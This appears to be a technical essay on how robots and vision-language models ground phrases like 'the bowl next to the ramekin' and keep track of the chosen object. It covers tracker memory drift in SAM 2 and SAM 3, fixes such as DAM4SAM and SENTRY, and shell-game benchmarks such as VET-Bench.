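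To find "the bowl next to the ramekin", the robot has to identify two objects and check the relation between them. If *y* is a candidate for the ramekin, the probability of the phrase is roughly

$$P(w \mid x) \propto P(\text{"bowl"} \mid x) \sum_y P(\text{"ramekin"} \mid y)\,P(\text{"next to"} \mid x, y)$$

If the robot mistakes another dish for the ramekin, it will therefore choose the wrong bowl too. Suppose there are two bowls, each beside a small dish, and the robot is 70% sure that the first dish is the ramekin. Then it can be only 70% sure that the person meant the first bowl, however clearly it sees both bowls.

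*Learning from Implicit Information in Natural Language Instructions for Robotic Manipulations* (Can, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that finds the object a phrase refers to in steps. For "the apple to the right of the black mug", the system marks the places on a grid that contain mugs, keeps those with black mugs, and shifts the marks to the right. It then keeps the marked places that contain apples and selects the one with the strongest mark.

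The system can also use an instruction to correct its labels. Suppose the vision system gives the fruit beside the mug a 35% chance of being an apple and a 65% chance of being a pear, and the language system would choose that fruit with probability 0.9 if it were an apple and 0.2 if it were a pear. Bayes' rule then raises the chance of "apple" to 71%. This works because people seldom ask for an apple that isn't there. Can and colleagues' system had 101 labels, so even two objects would have allowed 10,201 combinations. To limit the calculation, they considered only the two most likely labels for each object.

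Words such as "left" depend on a viewpoint. If the person faces the robot across the table, the cup "on my left" is on the robot's right, so the robot has to know the person's position and which way they are facing. Talmy counts the position of the speaker's or listener's body as a source of evidence separate from gesture. "The cup on the left" is harder to interpret, because the person may have adopted the robot's viewpoint to be helpful. The robot can treat the viewpoint as another unknown. If 70% of speakers in this situation use their own viewpoint, the word favours the cup on the person's left by 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. A system that always reads "left" as the left of its camera image will pick the wrong cup whenever the person means their own left, however sharp the image is.

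People also refer to things they have already discussed. Talmy argues that listeners use the same process to interpret "that" whether it refers to something in the room or in the conversation. Whitney and colleagues' system assumes that the person is probably still talking about the same object, and lowers its confidence by about 10% a second without new evidence. After every word, the model in *A Simple Generative Model of Incremental Reference Resolution* updates its estimate of which object is meant, and it can include gaze and pointing during the sentence.

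The robot also needs a record of its own side of the conversation. When Tellex's robot asked about a spoon, the person answered, "No, the other spoon." The answer makes sense only if the robot remembers which spoon it indicated. Or suppose an agent lists two storage volumes and the user replies, "delete the second one." The agent should consult the list the user saw, because a new listing might come back in a different order.

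### How a wrong choice affects later steps

FIT-MAC, a controller built by Li and colleagues, chooses its targets in two stages. The detector Grounding DINO proposes candidates, and in unclear cases a VLM picks one, using the phrase and the relation it describes. In one failure, the instruction was to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box and put it on a plate. The detector found the bowls, but the VLM chose the one next to the ramekin. The robot then grasped that bowl successfully.

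FIT-MAC stores the chosen object as a "target lock", includes it in the instructions to the VLA, and measures progress by the gripper's distance from it. This measure would have improved as the robot approached the wrong bowl, just as it would have for the right one. The controller also checks whether the locked object fits the description, but this check may repeat the original misreading of "next to". In a second failure, the VLM chose the right bowl but the gripper repeatedly failed to close on it, which is easier to detect because progress stops.

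Li and colleagues switched off each of the two remedies in turn to measure its effect. In one set of simulated tasks with moved objects, the robot succeeded in 94% of attempts with the full controller, 70% without target correction and 4% without help with the movements. In another set, where the robot had to tell bowls apart by their positions, it succeeded in 41% of attempts with the full controller and 25% without target correction. Correcting the target helped in both sets, but most attempts still failed when the task depended on spatial relations.

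FIT-MAC can also favour the candidate nearest the gripper when several fit the instruction. This works if the person wants any bowl (the kind reading), but if they meant a particular bowl (the individual reading), a bowl's distance from the gripper is no evidence that it is the one they meant.

A wrong instruction can be worse for a robot than no instruction. In simulated searches by He and colleagues, the robot found the target 48% of the time with no instruction, 62% with a gesture, 71% with words and 89% with both. A wrong gesture reduced success to 17%, and wrong words reduced it to 9%, because the robot became confident about the wrong object and stopped looking for the right one.

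A robot can recover from a wrong choice more easily if it stores the probabilities for all the candidates along with its choice. A record that contains only "cup A" looks the same whether the probability was 0.53 or 0.99. The probabilities also matter when an instruction mentions several objects. If the robot has a 91% chance of identifying each of three objects correctly, independently of the others, it has only a 75% chance of getting all three right.

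## Keeping track of the object while it is in view

Once the robot has chosen a cup, a program called a tracker follows that cup from one camera frame to the next, often 30 times a second. Some trackers detect every cup in each frame and then work out which is which. Others store views of the chosen cup and search each new frame for pixels that match them.

### Tracking by detection

A detector draws a box around every cup in the new frame but does not distinguish one cup from another. The tracker keeps a record, called a track, for each cup it has seen, and matches tracks to boxes in four steps.

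1. Predict where each cup should be now. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which estimates a cup's position and speed and how uncertain both are. When a new measurement arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it, and further if the measurement is more reliable than the prediction.
2. Ignore boxes that are too far from the prediction. While a cup is out of sight the uncertainty grows, so this limit has to widen, and more distractors fall inside it.
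3. Score each remaining pair of track and box. A common position score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For appearance, a neural network turns each cropped image into a list of numbers, and the tracker measures how similar the lists are.
4. Assign boxes to tracks so that the total score is as high as possible and no two tracks share a box. Two cups allow only two complete assignments, but ten allow 3,628,800. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

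Suppose two people slide their cups towards each other along a table. Cup A, the blue one the robot should fetch, is at pixel 100 and moves right by 10 pixels a frame. Cup B, which is green, is at pixel 140 and moves left at the same speed. An arm then hides both cups for three frames. For the fourth frame, the tracker predicts that they have passed each other, with A at 140 and B at 100. In fact both people stopped and pulled back, and the detector finds one cup at 105, which is A, and another at 135, which is B.

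To keep the arithmetic simple, let the position score be 1 − *d*/50, where *d* is the distance in pixels between the prediction and the box. The combined score weights position at one quarter and appearance at three quarters.

| Pair | Position | Appearance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup A, box at 105 (correct) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Cup A, box at 135 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Cup B, box at 105 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
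| Cup B, box at 135 (correct) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The wrong assignment wins by 1.8 to 0.6 on position alone, and the robot goes on to follow the green cup. The correct assignment wins by 1.5 to 1.2 on the combined score, but it would have lost by 1.4 to 1.2 if position and appearance had been weighted equally. If both cups were blue, all four appearance scores would be about 0.9, and the tracker would need to analyze the motion more closely.

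The benefit of matching by appearance depends on the video. *VSD-MOT* (2026) compared trackers on low-quality footage using HOTA, a measure that combines detection and identity. Hybrid-SORT scored 47.1 without appearance features and 49.4 with them. ByteTrack, which in its standard form matches by position alone, scored 51.2. ByteTrack also tries to match boxes that the detector was unsure about, which may matter more than appearance when the picture is poor.

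### Tracking with a memory

Recent trackers for a single chosen object mostly build on Meta's Segment Anything Model 2 (SAM 2) or its successor, SAM 3. *SAM3RL* (Čížek, Straka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92% of the trackers entered in the 2026 VOTS challenge came from this family. VOTS is a yearly competition in which trackers follow marked objects that pass behind things, leave the picture and return, often among similar objects.

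The user marks the cup in the first frame, which gives SAM 2 a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the cup. SAM 2 has seven memory slots. One permanently holds the first frame and the user's mask, and the other six hold the most recent frames and the masks SAM 2 produced for them.

When a new frame arrives, SAM 2 divides it into small patches and compares each patch with every patch in memory. In simplified form, the evidence that patch *i* belongs to the cup is

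$$c_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, m_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is a list of numbers describing the new patch, *k<sub>j</sub>* describes a stored patch, and *m<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the stored patch was inside the mask and 0 if not. A patch that resembles stored pieces of the cup gets a value near 1. Because memory holds whole frames, it also records the other cup as background, provided the mask excluded that cup.

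From this evidence, SAM 2 produces three candidate masks, predicts the IoU of each with the true mask, and outputs the one with the highest predicted IoU. It also calculates an object score, which estimates whether the target is visible. It then stores the new frame and mask in place of the oldest of the six recent ones.

At 30 frames a second, those six slots cover a fifth of a second. SAM 2 stores frames even when it finds no target, so if a hand hides the cup for that long, frames without the cup replace every recent view of it. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič, 2025) shows this happening in SAM 2.1, an improved version. The tracker followed a bus until something hid it completely, then failed to find it when it reappeared.

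### How drift arises

The user supplies only the first mask, and the tracker makes all the others. Suppose the cups touch and the mask includes a sliver of the green one. SAM 2 stores that mask, so in the next frame, patches of the green cup resemble something stored as part of the target. The new mask includes those patches, and perhaps a little more.

A rough model shows how far this can go. Let *e* be the share of the mask that lies on the wrong cup. Suppose each new mask copies the average error in memory and adds a small new error δ. If the first frame, which has no error, gets a share *w* of the weight, then

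$$e_{\text{new}} = (1 - w)\,e + \delta$$

The error settles where the two sides are equal, at *e* = δ/*w*. If all seven frames count equally and δ is 1%, the error settles at 7%, which is probably harmless. But if the cup turns until it hardly resembles the first frame, *w* may fall to 2%. The error then settles at 50%, with half the mask on the wrong cup. Real trackers are less regular, but the model explains why the user's original mask is so valuable and why it loses influence as the object changes.

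Similarly, an agent that edits documents from its own notes can keep the user's original request and the file's path where later notes can't overwrite them. It can then compare each new step with something it did not write.

A mask can also drift by growing or shrinking around the original target. *Models as Tools* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the target was one carriage of a train. SAM 3's mask tended to grow until it covered the whole train, because the train is a more coherent visual object than the carriage. In other cases the mask shrank to a small patch of high contrast. This is a practical version of the qua problem, since a mask of the carriage in the first frame is also a mask of part of a train.

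Trackers often store bad masks in memory. *SENTRY* (Alansari, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared human annotations with the masks stored by several SAM 2-based trackers. On tracking videos, on average, 16.8% of the stored masks had an IoU below 0.5 with the true object, and 5.1% had an IoU below 0.2. Some of these bad masks result from a failure rather than cause it, because a tracker that has already lost its target stores a bad mask at every update.

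### When to update the memory

A tracker learns to follow the distractor if it updates its memory too readily, but if it updates too rarely, it loses an object that changes appearance, such as a cup whose handle turns out of sight. DAM4SAM, which Videnović and colleagues built on SAM 2.1, divides the memory in two to address both problems.

DAM4SAM divides its memory into two parts. One part holds three recent views, which help it draw an accurate mask. Apart from the latest view, DAM4SAM updates this part only every fifth frame, and never when the mask is empty. The other part holds the first frame and up to three "anchor" frames, which show the target alongside a distractor that was correctly marked as background.

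To find anchor frames, DAM4SAM uses the two candidate masks that SAM 2.1 rejects. Videnović and colleagues noticed that shortly before a failure, one of these often covers the distractor. DAM4SAM draws one box around the chosen mask and another around that mask together with the largest connected piece of an alternative. If the first box has less than 70% of the area of the second, it treats this as a sign of a distractor. For example, the box around a cup might measure 60 by 80 pixels, while a box around that cup and a second one beside it measures 150 by 80. The ratio of the areas is 0.4, so the frame is a candidate for an anchor frame.

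DAM4SAM stores the candidate only if tracking also looks reliable. The predicted IoU must exceed 0.8, and the mask's area must be within 20% of its median over the last ten frames.

Videnović and colleagues tested each part of this design on DiDi, a set of 180 videos from existing benchmarks. They chose videos in which at least a third of the frames contain something similar to the target. Robustness is the percentage of frames in which the tracker stays on the target, and quality is an overall score out of 100.

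| Update rule | Quality | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Store every frame (SAM 2.1) | 64.9 | 88.7 |
| Skip frames with an empty mask | 66.5 | 90.3 |
| Also store only every fifth frame | 66.7 | 91.4 |
| Add anchors whenever tracking looks reliable | 67.2 | 93.2 |
| Add anchors whenever a distractor appears | 64.4 | 91.3 |
| Add anchors only when both are true (DAM4SAM) | 69.4 | 94.4 |

Frames with distractors are the most useful to remember, but their masks are also the most likely to be wrong. When the tracker stored these frames without a reliability check (fifth row), its quality score fell below that of unmodified SAM 2.1.

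The same researchers made DiDi and DAM4SAM, so results on other benchmarks matter too. On VOTS2024, where the organisers' server holds the correct answers, DAM4SAM raised the quality score from 66.1 to 71.1, close to the winning entry's 72.2. It still failed when the background looked almost the same as the target, such as when a white rabbit ran in front of an avalanche.

### Checking a mask before storing it

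DAM4SAM's reliability check still depends partly on SAM 2's own confidence. SENTRY also tests whether a candidate mask is consistent with the target's recent movement. It can work with several trackers and needs no further training.

SENTRY first collects candidates from SAM 2's alternative masks and from other regions that resemble the target in the first frame. It then tracks each candidate backwards through the previous ten frames and compares the result with the path it has recorded for the target:

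$$s_i = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \text{IoU}\left(b_i^{\,t-k},\; b_{\text{target}}^{\,t-k}\right)$$

Each *b* is a box in an earlier frame. If the mask has just jumped to the green cup, tracking it backwards leads to the green cup's earlier positions, which overlap little with the blue cup's path. SENTRY also follows the rejected candidates for a while, which helps it filter out masks that move with a distractor. It stores the candidate with the highest score. If no candidate reaches 0.3, SENTRY shifts the previous mask to the position that a Kalman filter predicts.

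Alansari and colleagues report these main scores for the largest versions of the trackers. VOT2020 and VOT2022 are earlier, single-target editions of the competition that became VOTS.

| Tracker | VOT2020 | VOT2022 | VOTS2024 | DiDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2 | 68.1 | 69.2 | 66.1 | 64.9 |
| SAM 2 with SENTRY | 69.0 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| DAM4SAM | 72.3 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 69.4 |
| DAM4SAM with SENTRY | 73.2 | 75.9 | 71.5 | 70.5 |

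SENTRY's gains are consistent but much smaller than DAM4SAM's. Across the trackers, it reduced the share of bad masks in memory from 16.8% to 10.5%, but the average overlap between the output masks and the target rose only from 72.0 to 73.6. Nearly all of that improvement came from masks that covered less area outside the target, while the trackers missed as much of the target as before.

SENTRY helped most when added to a tracker that relied too heavily on predicted motion. SAMURAI chooses the SAM 2 mask with the highest weighted sum of two scores, one for agreement with a Kalman prediction and one for mask quality (Alansari, Naseer and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Memory Design in SAM-Based Visual Object Tracking*). On TNL2K, a benchmark with many abrupt movements, SAMURAI scored 50.6 alone and 59.6 with SENTRY, while plain SAM 2 scored 56.7. The crossing cups showed the same weakness,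 since the position score was high for a movement that never took place.

These checks take time. SENTRY reduced SAM 2's speed from 44 to about 33 frames a second on a data-centre graphics processor. A robot with a slower processor may have to act on an old position. The VOT2022 real-time test simulates this by reusing the last prediction when a tracker misses its deadline. At 20 frames a second, DAM4SAM's score fell from 75.3 to 63.5.

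### SAM 3 and trained memory rules

SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, is more selective about which frames it keeps in memory. It always keeps the latest frame, but keeps older ones only if it had high confidence that the target was visible. In the 2025 comparison by Alansari and colleagues, unmodified SAM 3 scored 72.7 on VOTS2024 and 70.9 on DiDi, slightly better than SAM 2 with both DAM4SAM and SENTRY. DAM4SAM's memory rules added 5.0 points to SAM 2's score on VOTS2024, but only 0.3 to SAM 3's.

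Čížek and colleagues also found that rules written for SAM 2 transferred poorly to SAM 3, so they trained a small neural network to manage the memory instead. After each update, the network receives the age, confidence scores, appearance and mask shape of every stored frame and picks one to discard. It can also reject the new frame. During training, it received a reward when the tracker did better than unmodified SAM 3 on the same frame.

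The resulting tracker, SAM3RL, had the best score on 10 of 12 benchmarks and beat SAM 3 by 3.6 points on VOTS2026. It runs slightly faster than SAM 3 because it updates the memory only every sixth frame. *The Third Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2025 Challenge Results* (Kristan, Matas and colleagues, 2025) introduced a real-time version of the VOTS competition. SAM3RL scored 75.1 on that version, 1.8 points less than without a time limit, while SAM 3's score fell by 4.3 points.

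Harder videos still cause many errors. *Pseudo-Label Enhanced Cascaded Framework* (2025) describes MOSEv2, a benchmark in which each target has an average of 13.6 similar distractors and about 62% of targets disappear at some point. *VOS-Agent* (2026) won the 2026 competition on these videos with a score of 69.8. It uses SAM 3 for ordinary targets, a separate tracker for tiny ones, and a VLM for those that need a description in words. The runner-up, from *Competitive Memory Readout for Robust Video Object Segmentation* (2026), scored 66.2. It compares the target's memory with evidence about other objects of the same class, and had far more trouble when targets returned than when they disappeared.

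The winning entry for one task in *Perception Test 2026* (2026) also combines a VLM with SAM 3. Gemini 3.7 Flash identifies the objects that answer a question about a video and marks them once a second, and SAM 3 fills in their positions in the frames between. The system merges the two sets of positions only when they pass reliability checks. However, it tracks both forwards and backwards through a finished recording, and a robot following a cup doesn't have future frames to use.

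### The risk over a long task

Suppose a tracker has a 2% chance of an identity switch each time the cups cross. The chance that it makes no switch in 50 crossings is

$$(1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 0.36$$

A robot with a 2% risk of switching objects at each crossing has an even chance of getting through 34 crossings without a switch. To have a 95% chance over 50 crossings, it would need a risk of about 0.1% per crossing, a twentieth of its current risk. If it instead checks after each crossing and corrects nine switches out of ten, the remaining risk is 0.2% per crossing, and it has about a 90% chance of completing all 50 without an uncorrected switch.

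With only two cups, a second switch can bring the tracker back to the right one. After 50 crossings, the tracker is on the right cup in about 56% of runs, but it stays on that cup throughout in only 36%. In the 20% that make up the difference, it follows the wrong cup for a while and returns by luck. A test that checks only the last frame would count those runs as successes.

The calculation assumes the crossings are independent. In a memory-based tracker, an error at one crossing can stay in memory and make the next crossing riskier. But if most of the risk comes from a few difficult scenes, more runs will finish without a switch than the average suggests.

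Benchmark scores do not give the risk per crossing. DAM4SAM's robustness of 94.4% on DiDi could mean that it lost the target for the last 84 frames of every 1,500-frame video, or that it lost about 10 of the 180 videos at the start and followed the rest perfectly. A developer who needs that risk has to count crossings and switches.

### Which signals warn of a switch

A tracker's confidence mostly measures how well a mask fits some object, so it may stay high after the tracker switches to the wrong cup. The table compares the signals described so far. Much of the comparison is based on how trackers calculate these signals, not on experiments on switches.

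| Signal | Around the switch | Once the tracker is settled on the wrong cup |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted IoU | May dip | High, because the mask fits the wrong cup |
| Object score | Falls if something hides the cup | High, because a cup is visible |
| Similarity to recent memory | May dip | High, once new frames have replaced the old ones |
| Mask area compared with recent frames | Jumps if the cups differ in size | Normal after about six frames |
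| SENTRY's backward check | Low | High, once the recorded path is the wrong cup's |
| Alternative masks | Often cover the distractor beforehand | May cover the original cup if it is nearby |
| Similarity to the first frame | Falls if the cups look different | Stays low, unless the cups look alike |
| Agreement with a second tracker | Lost | Stays lost, unless the second tracker switches too |

Several of these warnings last less than a second. DAM4SAM compares a mask's area with the median area over the last ten frames, so after six frames on the wrong cup, that cup determines the median. SENTRY's recorded path covers ten frames, or a third of a second. A robot should therefore save any warning when it occurs and resolve it before grasping the cup, because by then all the current readings may look normal.

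Comparing the object with the first frame stays useful for longer, because the tracker never overwrites that frame. But similarity can also fall when the right cup turns round or moves into shadow, so a low score is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that the tracker has switched to another object.

ACTrack, a system by Cai and colleagues, runs SAM 3 alongside a second tracker that compares each frame with a stored image of the target, and checks whether the two have chosen different objects. If they disagree for several frames in a row, a VLM compares both candidates with the first frame and decides which is right. If it rejects SAM 3's choice, ACTrack gives SAM 3 a new starting mark. The two trackers are not fully independent, because SAM 3's position determines where the second one searches. If SAM 3 jumps to a distractor far from the target, the second tracker may search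 only the area around the distractor and choose it as well.

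## Telling identical objects apart by following their motion

If two cups look identical, the robot can't tell which one the person pointed at by comparing them with the first frame. The cups differ only in where they have been, so the robot has to track the right one continuously from the moment the person points.

### How far an object may move between frames

Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, give a condition under which the paths of identical objects are unambiguous. Let *d* be the largest distance that any object moves from one frame to the next, and let Δ be the smallest distance between any two objects in a frame. The condition is

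$$2d < \Delta$$

It works because each cup has only one possible match in the next frame. If a cup had two, both would lie within *d* of its old position, and so within 2*d* of each other, which the condition rules out.

The two cups on the table are 20 cm apart, so each must move less than 10 cm between frames. A cup sliding at 60 cm a second moves 2 cm between frames at 30 frames a second, which is safe, but 12 cm at 5 frames a second, which is too far. If the cups pass each other and their centres come within 10 cm, the limit drops to 5 cm, and the camera has to deliver more than 12 frames a second for a cup moving at the same speed.

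Hidden frames also lengthen the time between clear views. If an arm covers the passing cups for two frames at 30 frames a second, each cup can move 6 cm before it is next visible. Twice 6 cm is more than 10 cm, so a tracker can lose track of the cups in a tenth of a second. A tracker that predicts motion can sometimes follow them through a longer gap, but its prediction can also be wrong, as it was for the two cups that stopped and pulled back behind an arm.

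### VET-Bench

In March 2026, Liu and Lee released VET-Bench, a set of 100 computer-generated videos, each about 12 seconds long. In 50 of them, a ball goes under one of three identical cups. In the other 50, the queen of hearts turns face down beside two other cards. Five two-second swaps follow, and the model has to give the final position of the ball or queen (left, middle or right). No single frame during the shuffle shows where the target is or which objects are trading places.

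Liu and Lee tested 16 VLMs, and all of them scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Most were nearly perfect without swaps, but accuracy fell sharply after a single swap and soon reached chance. Even with only two objects, the models did little better than guessing.

The models' written reasoning shows some of what went wrong. Kimi-K2.5 wrote that the cups had returned to their original positions. Any shuffle of identical cups looks that way if you compare only the first and last frames. Gemini-3-Pro listed the swaps and updated the ball's position sensibly after each, but some of the swaps had never happened. In videos without any swaps, the Gemini 3 models often invented a series of them when asked where the ball ended up, but were almost always right when asked where it started.

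Liu and Lee also checked an older benchmark, the Perception Test, which contains real videos of people playing cup games. In some clips, the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, or someone lifted them at the end. Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on the full set of cup games, but only 36% on the 107 clips left after Liu and Lee removed those with these give-aways. It scored 31% on the 65 remaining clips that had three cups and at least one swap.

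A low frame rate may explain some of the failures on VET-Bench, but it can't be the main explanation. Liu and Lee made each swap last two seconds so that a model sampling one frame a second would see at least two frames of it, which they consider enough. But in a trajectory on their project page, a card moves sideways by 164 units in one second, and neighbouring positions are only 250 units apart. Twice that movement is 328 units, which is more than the spacing, so the continuity condition fails at one frame a second. However, in *Ask About the Right Moment*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave several open models up to eight frames a second, and the models still scored only between 22% and 40%.

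### Writing the path down

To fix this, Liu and Lee have the model write out the object's path before it answers. They used Molmo2, a VLM already trained to track objects. If a user asks it to track the queen, it lists the queen's coordinates every half second. If the user asks where the queen ends up, it just answers "Left" and is right about as often as chance.

To connect the two abilities, Liu and Lee trained Molmo2 on 300 text examples that each gave an artificial trajectory and then the answer it implied. The training used no videos and took three minutes on one graphics processor. Accuracy on VET-Bench rose to 91%. In one of the resulting trajectories, the queen starts at a horizontal position of 500, moves to 750, returns to 500 and finishes at 750, so the model answers "right".

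A written path also makes some errors easy to detect. In one failure that Liu and Lee report, the cup's horizontal position jumps 473 units in half a second, from 292 to 765, while its largest ordinary step in the same trajectory is about 190. A short program could have flagged this as an identity switch without processing the video.

The remedy has not worked well on other videos. Yang and colleagues found that the trained model scored 32.7% on the 107 real cup games.

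### What the theorem covers

Liu and Lee also proved a theorem about how hard this kind of tracking is. Between each pair of frames, the objects undergo some rearrangement, or permutation, π<sub>t</sub>. The result of the whole video is all of these applied in order:

$$\pi = \pi_{T-1} \circ \cdots \circ \pi_1 \circ \pi_0$$

The order of the swaps affects where the ball ends up. Suppose the ball is under the cup at position 1. If someone swaps the cups at positions 1 and 2 and then those at positions 2 and 3, the ball ends at position 3. If they make the same two swaps in the opposite order, it ends at position 2. A model therefore can't find the ball just by counting how often each swap occurred.

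It can, however, combine the permutations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 permutations and 20 for about a million. NC<sup>1</sup> is the class of problems that circuits can solve in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Liu and Lee proved that tracking five or more identical objects is NC<sup>1</sup>-complete, meaning that it is in this class and is as hard as any problem in it. Their proof shows how to turn any sequence of swaps of neighbouring objects into a video that satisfies the continuity condition. A program that could track the objects in every such video could therefore work out the result of any sequence of swaps among five objects, a problem already known to be NC<sup>1</sup>-complete.

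VLMs are built on transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Earlier work showed that a transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in the class TC<sup>0</sup>, which need only a fixed number of rounds. Most complexity theorists believe that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NC<sup>1</sup>. If so, no transformer that answers directly can track five identical objects through videos of every length. Written reasoning avoids this limit because each new word gives the network another pass through its layers. The limit also doesn't apply when the objects look different, since the model can match the first frame to the last and ignore the shuffle.

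The theorem doesn't explain the scores on VET-Bench, which has three objects and five swaps, because the proof needs at least five objects and concerns videos of unlimited length. With two objects, the model only has to work out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which a fixed-depth transformer can do in principle. When models wrote out their reasoning and still failed, Liu and Lee attribute the failures to perception, because the models reasoned correctly about swaps they had misperceived.

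Models are also hard to train on this task. Liu and Lee trained a small VLM on 500 cup videos with only the final answers, and it was still guessing after 60 passes through the data. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, had more success by also training a model to name the ball's position throughout the video. Their version of Qwen3.5-4B solved all of VET-Bench with one-word answers, but it scored only 37% on cup games with 16 swaps, twice the maximum in the cup games it was trained on.

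Ye and colleagues then looked for the first layer from which they could read the ball's position. It moved about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps, so the network ran out of layers after about ten swaps. The theorem doesn't apply to these games because they had only three cups. A method that needs fewer layers may exist, but the model didn't learn one.

They addressed this by changing the network so that each attention layer can use its own earlier output as the video continues. The number of updates then grows with the length of the video. The changed model scored 91% on the 16-swap cup games. On games that show each swap as a single image, it scored 99% with 50 swaps and 84% with 100, after training on at most 30 swaps. But on ordinary videos, it scored 7.7 points lower than the unchanged model on questions about the order of events.

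### How newer models do

The best models can now solve VET-Bench. The table combines results from Yang and colleagues and from Ye and colleagues. The GPT and Claude models all reasoned before answering.

| Accuracy (%) | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Real cup games | Cups, 16 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 34 | 40 | 36.4 | – |
| Molmo2 with written paths | 92 | 90 | 32.7 | 70 |
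| GPT-5.5 | 94 | 96 | 68.2 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96 | 100 | – | 34 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 84 | 92 | – | 78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | – |

GPT-6.1 Sol probably did not memorise the answers. It still scored 91.3% when Yang and colleagues mirrored the real cup games from left to right, which changes many of the answers. It also solved all 56 new card videos they had made but not released.

Reasoning before answering raised GPT-6 Sol's score on the five-swap cup videos from 30% to 84%. Long games remain difficult even with reasoning, as Claude Opus 5.5's fall from 96% to 34% shows.

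For weaker models, Yang and colleagues use a tracker, SAM 2.1, to number every cup and follow it through the shuffle. The VLM only has to identify which numbered cup the ball was under just after it disappeared. The program then looks up where that cup finished. This method raised the small model Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 28% to 100% on both parts of VET-Bench, and from 33.6% to 51.4% on the real cup games.

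The timing of the question mattered. When Yang and colleagues showed the VLM the same numbered tracks but asked where the ball was at the end, it scored 28% on the cup videos. It scored only 38% when given both the tracker's result and the video, because it often relied on its own reading of the video. For a robot with a similar model, this is another reason to store the binding as soon as the person points. With a stronger model, the tracker's errors can outweigh its benefits. GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the real cup games fell from 92.5% to 71% when the model had to use the tracker.

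### Seeing a swap and combining it with earlier ones

To follow the ball, a model has to see each swap correctly and then update the ball's position. Results from two other benchmarks conflict on which step is harder.

Cohen and Mooney (2025), in *MET-Bench*, tested models on a shell game, chess and Minecraft. In the shell game, each swap is a separate image designed to be easy to read. The six models they checked identified single swaps perfectly but mostly guessed when given ten swap images in a row. GPT-4o was right 36.6% of the time with images and 98.2% of the time with the same swaps in words. When it translated each image into words before working out the answer, it again scored 98.2%. In chess, the same two-step method raised its score from 83.4% to 92.8%. Cohen and Mooney conclude that the main weakness is reasoning about images, since the models could identify what each image showed.

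Models trained to reason at length did better on these images. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right every time on the ten-swap games. Training on one format did not help with the other. Cohen and Mooney trained the small model Gemma 3 4B on the shell game in words. Its score with words rose from 37.6% to 92.2%, but its score with images stayed at chance. Training on images improved its score with images but not with words.

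VSTAT, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, June 2026), points to perception instead. It has 1,500 questions about 834 video clips of cup games, sliding puzzles, basketball, cooking and many other activities. People scored 90.5%, although the participants included some of the researchers and could replay the clips. The best model, Gemini-3.1 Pro, scored 44.4%. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would have scored 37.8%.

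Yu and colleagues examined Gemini-3.1 Pro's reasoning on 70 questions and sorted its errors into three types. In more than half of the errors, the model failed to recognise an event correctly, such as which two cups had swapped. In a second group, it failed to link an object to its earlier appearances. In one volleyball clip, for example, it gave the same player a new shirt number at each touch of the ball. In the smallest group, it identified the right swap but failed to update the ball's location.

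When they also replaced some simple animations with written descriptions of every event, Gemini-3.1 Pro answered perfectly. Slowing down five-second videos so that the model saw every event raised its score only from 51.4% to 53.6%, so missing frames were not the main problem.

The two findings are compatible because the tests make different steps difficult. Each image in *MET-Bench* shows a complete swap, so a model can fail only by combining the swaps badly. In VSTAT and VET-Bench, the model first has to recognise each swap from movement. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that the harder step also varies between models. GPT-6 Sol scored 97% on 50 swaps shown as images and 78% on 16 swaps shown as video, so its main difficulty was probably recognising the swaps from movement. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40% on the images and 34% on the video, which suggests that it also had trouble combining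 the swaps.

*Temporal Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a training method that raised a model's VSTAT score from 34.7% to 37.4%, still slightly below the score for always giving the most common answer. The paper warns that a model can gain points by giving common answers more often, without using the video.

Tracking objects in varied real videos is still hard for newer models. Yang and colleagues also used TOC-Bench, a set of questions about when and how often objects in real videos disappear, return or change place. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.5%, while random answers would score about 30%.

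### How people keep track

People can follow several identical objects at once. In *Tracking Multiple Independent Targets* (1988), Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm showed viewers ten identical plus signs. One to five of them flashed to mark them as targets, and then all ten moved unpredictably for several seconds. When a flash appeared later, viewers had to decide whether it was on a target. They made more mistakes as the number of targets rose, but still did well with five. To explain this, Pylyshyn proposed that the visual system has a small set of indexes, which stay attached to objects as they move without recording what the objects look like.

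Liu and Lee suggest that people solve the shell game by using eye movements to keep track of the ball, much as a model does by writing out its reasoning. Eye movements may help, but Pylyshyn and Storm's viewers tracked identical moving objects while looking at a fixed point.

Alvarez and Franconeri (2007) found that people could follow about eight identical objects if they moved slowly, but only one at very high speeds. Pylyshyn (2004) gave each target, meaning each object to be followed, its own label at the start. Viewers could often pick out the targets at the end but were much worse at recalling which label each one had. A robot that has to wash two of four identical cups only needs to track which two are targets, but a robot that has to give one cup to Anna and another to Ben needs a separate record for each cup.

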